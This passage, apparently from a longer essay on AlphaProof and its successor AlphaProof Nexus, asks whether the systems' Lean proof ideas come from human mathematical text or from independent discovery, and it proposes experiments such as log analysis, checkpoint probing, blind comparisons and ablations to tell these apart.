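Google DeepMind's later system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies more on general language models. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proof steps in Lean and receives any error messages before its next attempt. The original AlphaProof's network never received such messages. A saved run of Nexus could therefore record the model's mistakes and how it responded to them, which is much closer to what someone studying its reasoning would want. Nexus has four versions of increasing complexity, so researchers can also compare how each addition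 affects the proofs.

Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that Nexus has resolved long-standing open problems without human help. An open problem has no known solution, so Nexus could not have copied a whole proof. The techniques in the proof could still come from human writing, and Gemini was trained on a great deal of it. This makes it harder to tell where the ideas originate with Nexus than with AlphaProof, despite Nexus's stronger results.

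### Tests that would separate the explanations

Search logs would be the most direct evidence. For Problem 2, a log could show when ab + 1 first appeared, what the network had tried before it, and whether Gemini had put it in a variant. In July 2024, Jiang wrote in Wieser's thread that he would like to see the network's outputs at different points in a search. No such record of the contest searches is publicly known.

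Google DeepMind could run a related test without the original logs. It could give the relevant goal from Problem 2 to versions of the network saved at different stages of training, and measure how likely each is to propose a tactic containing ab + 1. If the idea came from human text, the probability should already be fairly high before reinforcement learning begins. If AlphaProof discovered it through practice, the probability should start near zero and rise later. A jump during test-time training would suggest that the idea came from practising on variants of the problem. Hubert and colleagues compare the saved versions by how many problems they solve, not by how likely they are to propose a particular tactic.

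A blind comparison would address the earlier doubt about whether the proofs resemble human ones once the odd code is gone. An editor would put machine and human proofs into the same style, remove the comments and names, and ask mathematicians to tell them apart. Renshaw's cleaned-up version of Problem 2 already does this editing for one machine proof. Epoch AI compared solutions closely, but knew which ones came from machines. A blind test would also need human proofs by people who found their own solutions, because Myers's Lean versions follow the official ones.

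Such a test works best on problems with several good solutions, such as Problems 1 and 6 of 2024. If a system repeatedly used the approaches most common in human writing rather than equally short alternatives, training would be the likely cause. If it used whatever was shortest in Lean, an approach's popularity among humans would seem irrelevant. In the forum thread, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, suggested comparing an AI's solution to one of those problems with the known human one. Some of the problems have recent solutions short enough to print in full on the site.

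Myers's suggested test on unsolved problems could also help. He thought that even if a system solved none of them, it would be informative to see which known facts about them it found and which it missed. A system that rediscovered only standard textbook facts would give a different impression from one that found obscure facts but missed famous ones.

The most demanding test of independent discovery is to train a system without human-derived problems, close to what Jiang described. The system would have to generate its own statements, and it could not start from a network trained on human mathematics. If it still produced ab + 1, or a rounding function for Problem 6, independent discovery would be much easier to believe. Jiang thought that AlphaGeometry already came close to working this way, so geometry offers a partial precedent. AlphaProof does not work this way, since every version the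 article reports began with human text and Mathlib.

Even this experiment would leave some human influence in place, because people wrote Lean's library and chose its definitions. A system that can call `Int.ceil` has an advantage on any problem that needs rounding. A cheaper and more precise version would remove one technique at a time. Researchers could train two otherwise identical networks, one on the full training material and one without any text, theorem or training problem that uses the exponent trick from Problem 2, and see whether both find ab + 1.
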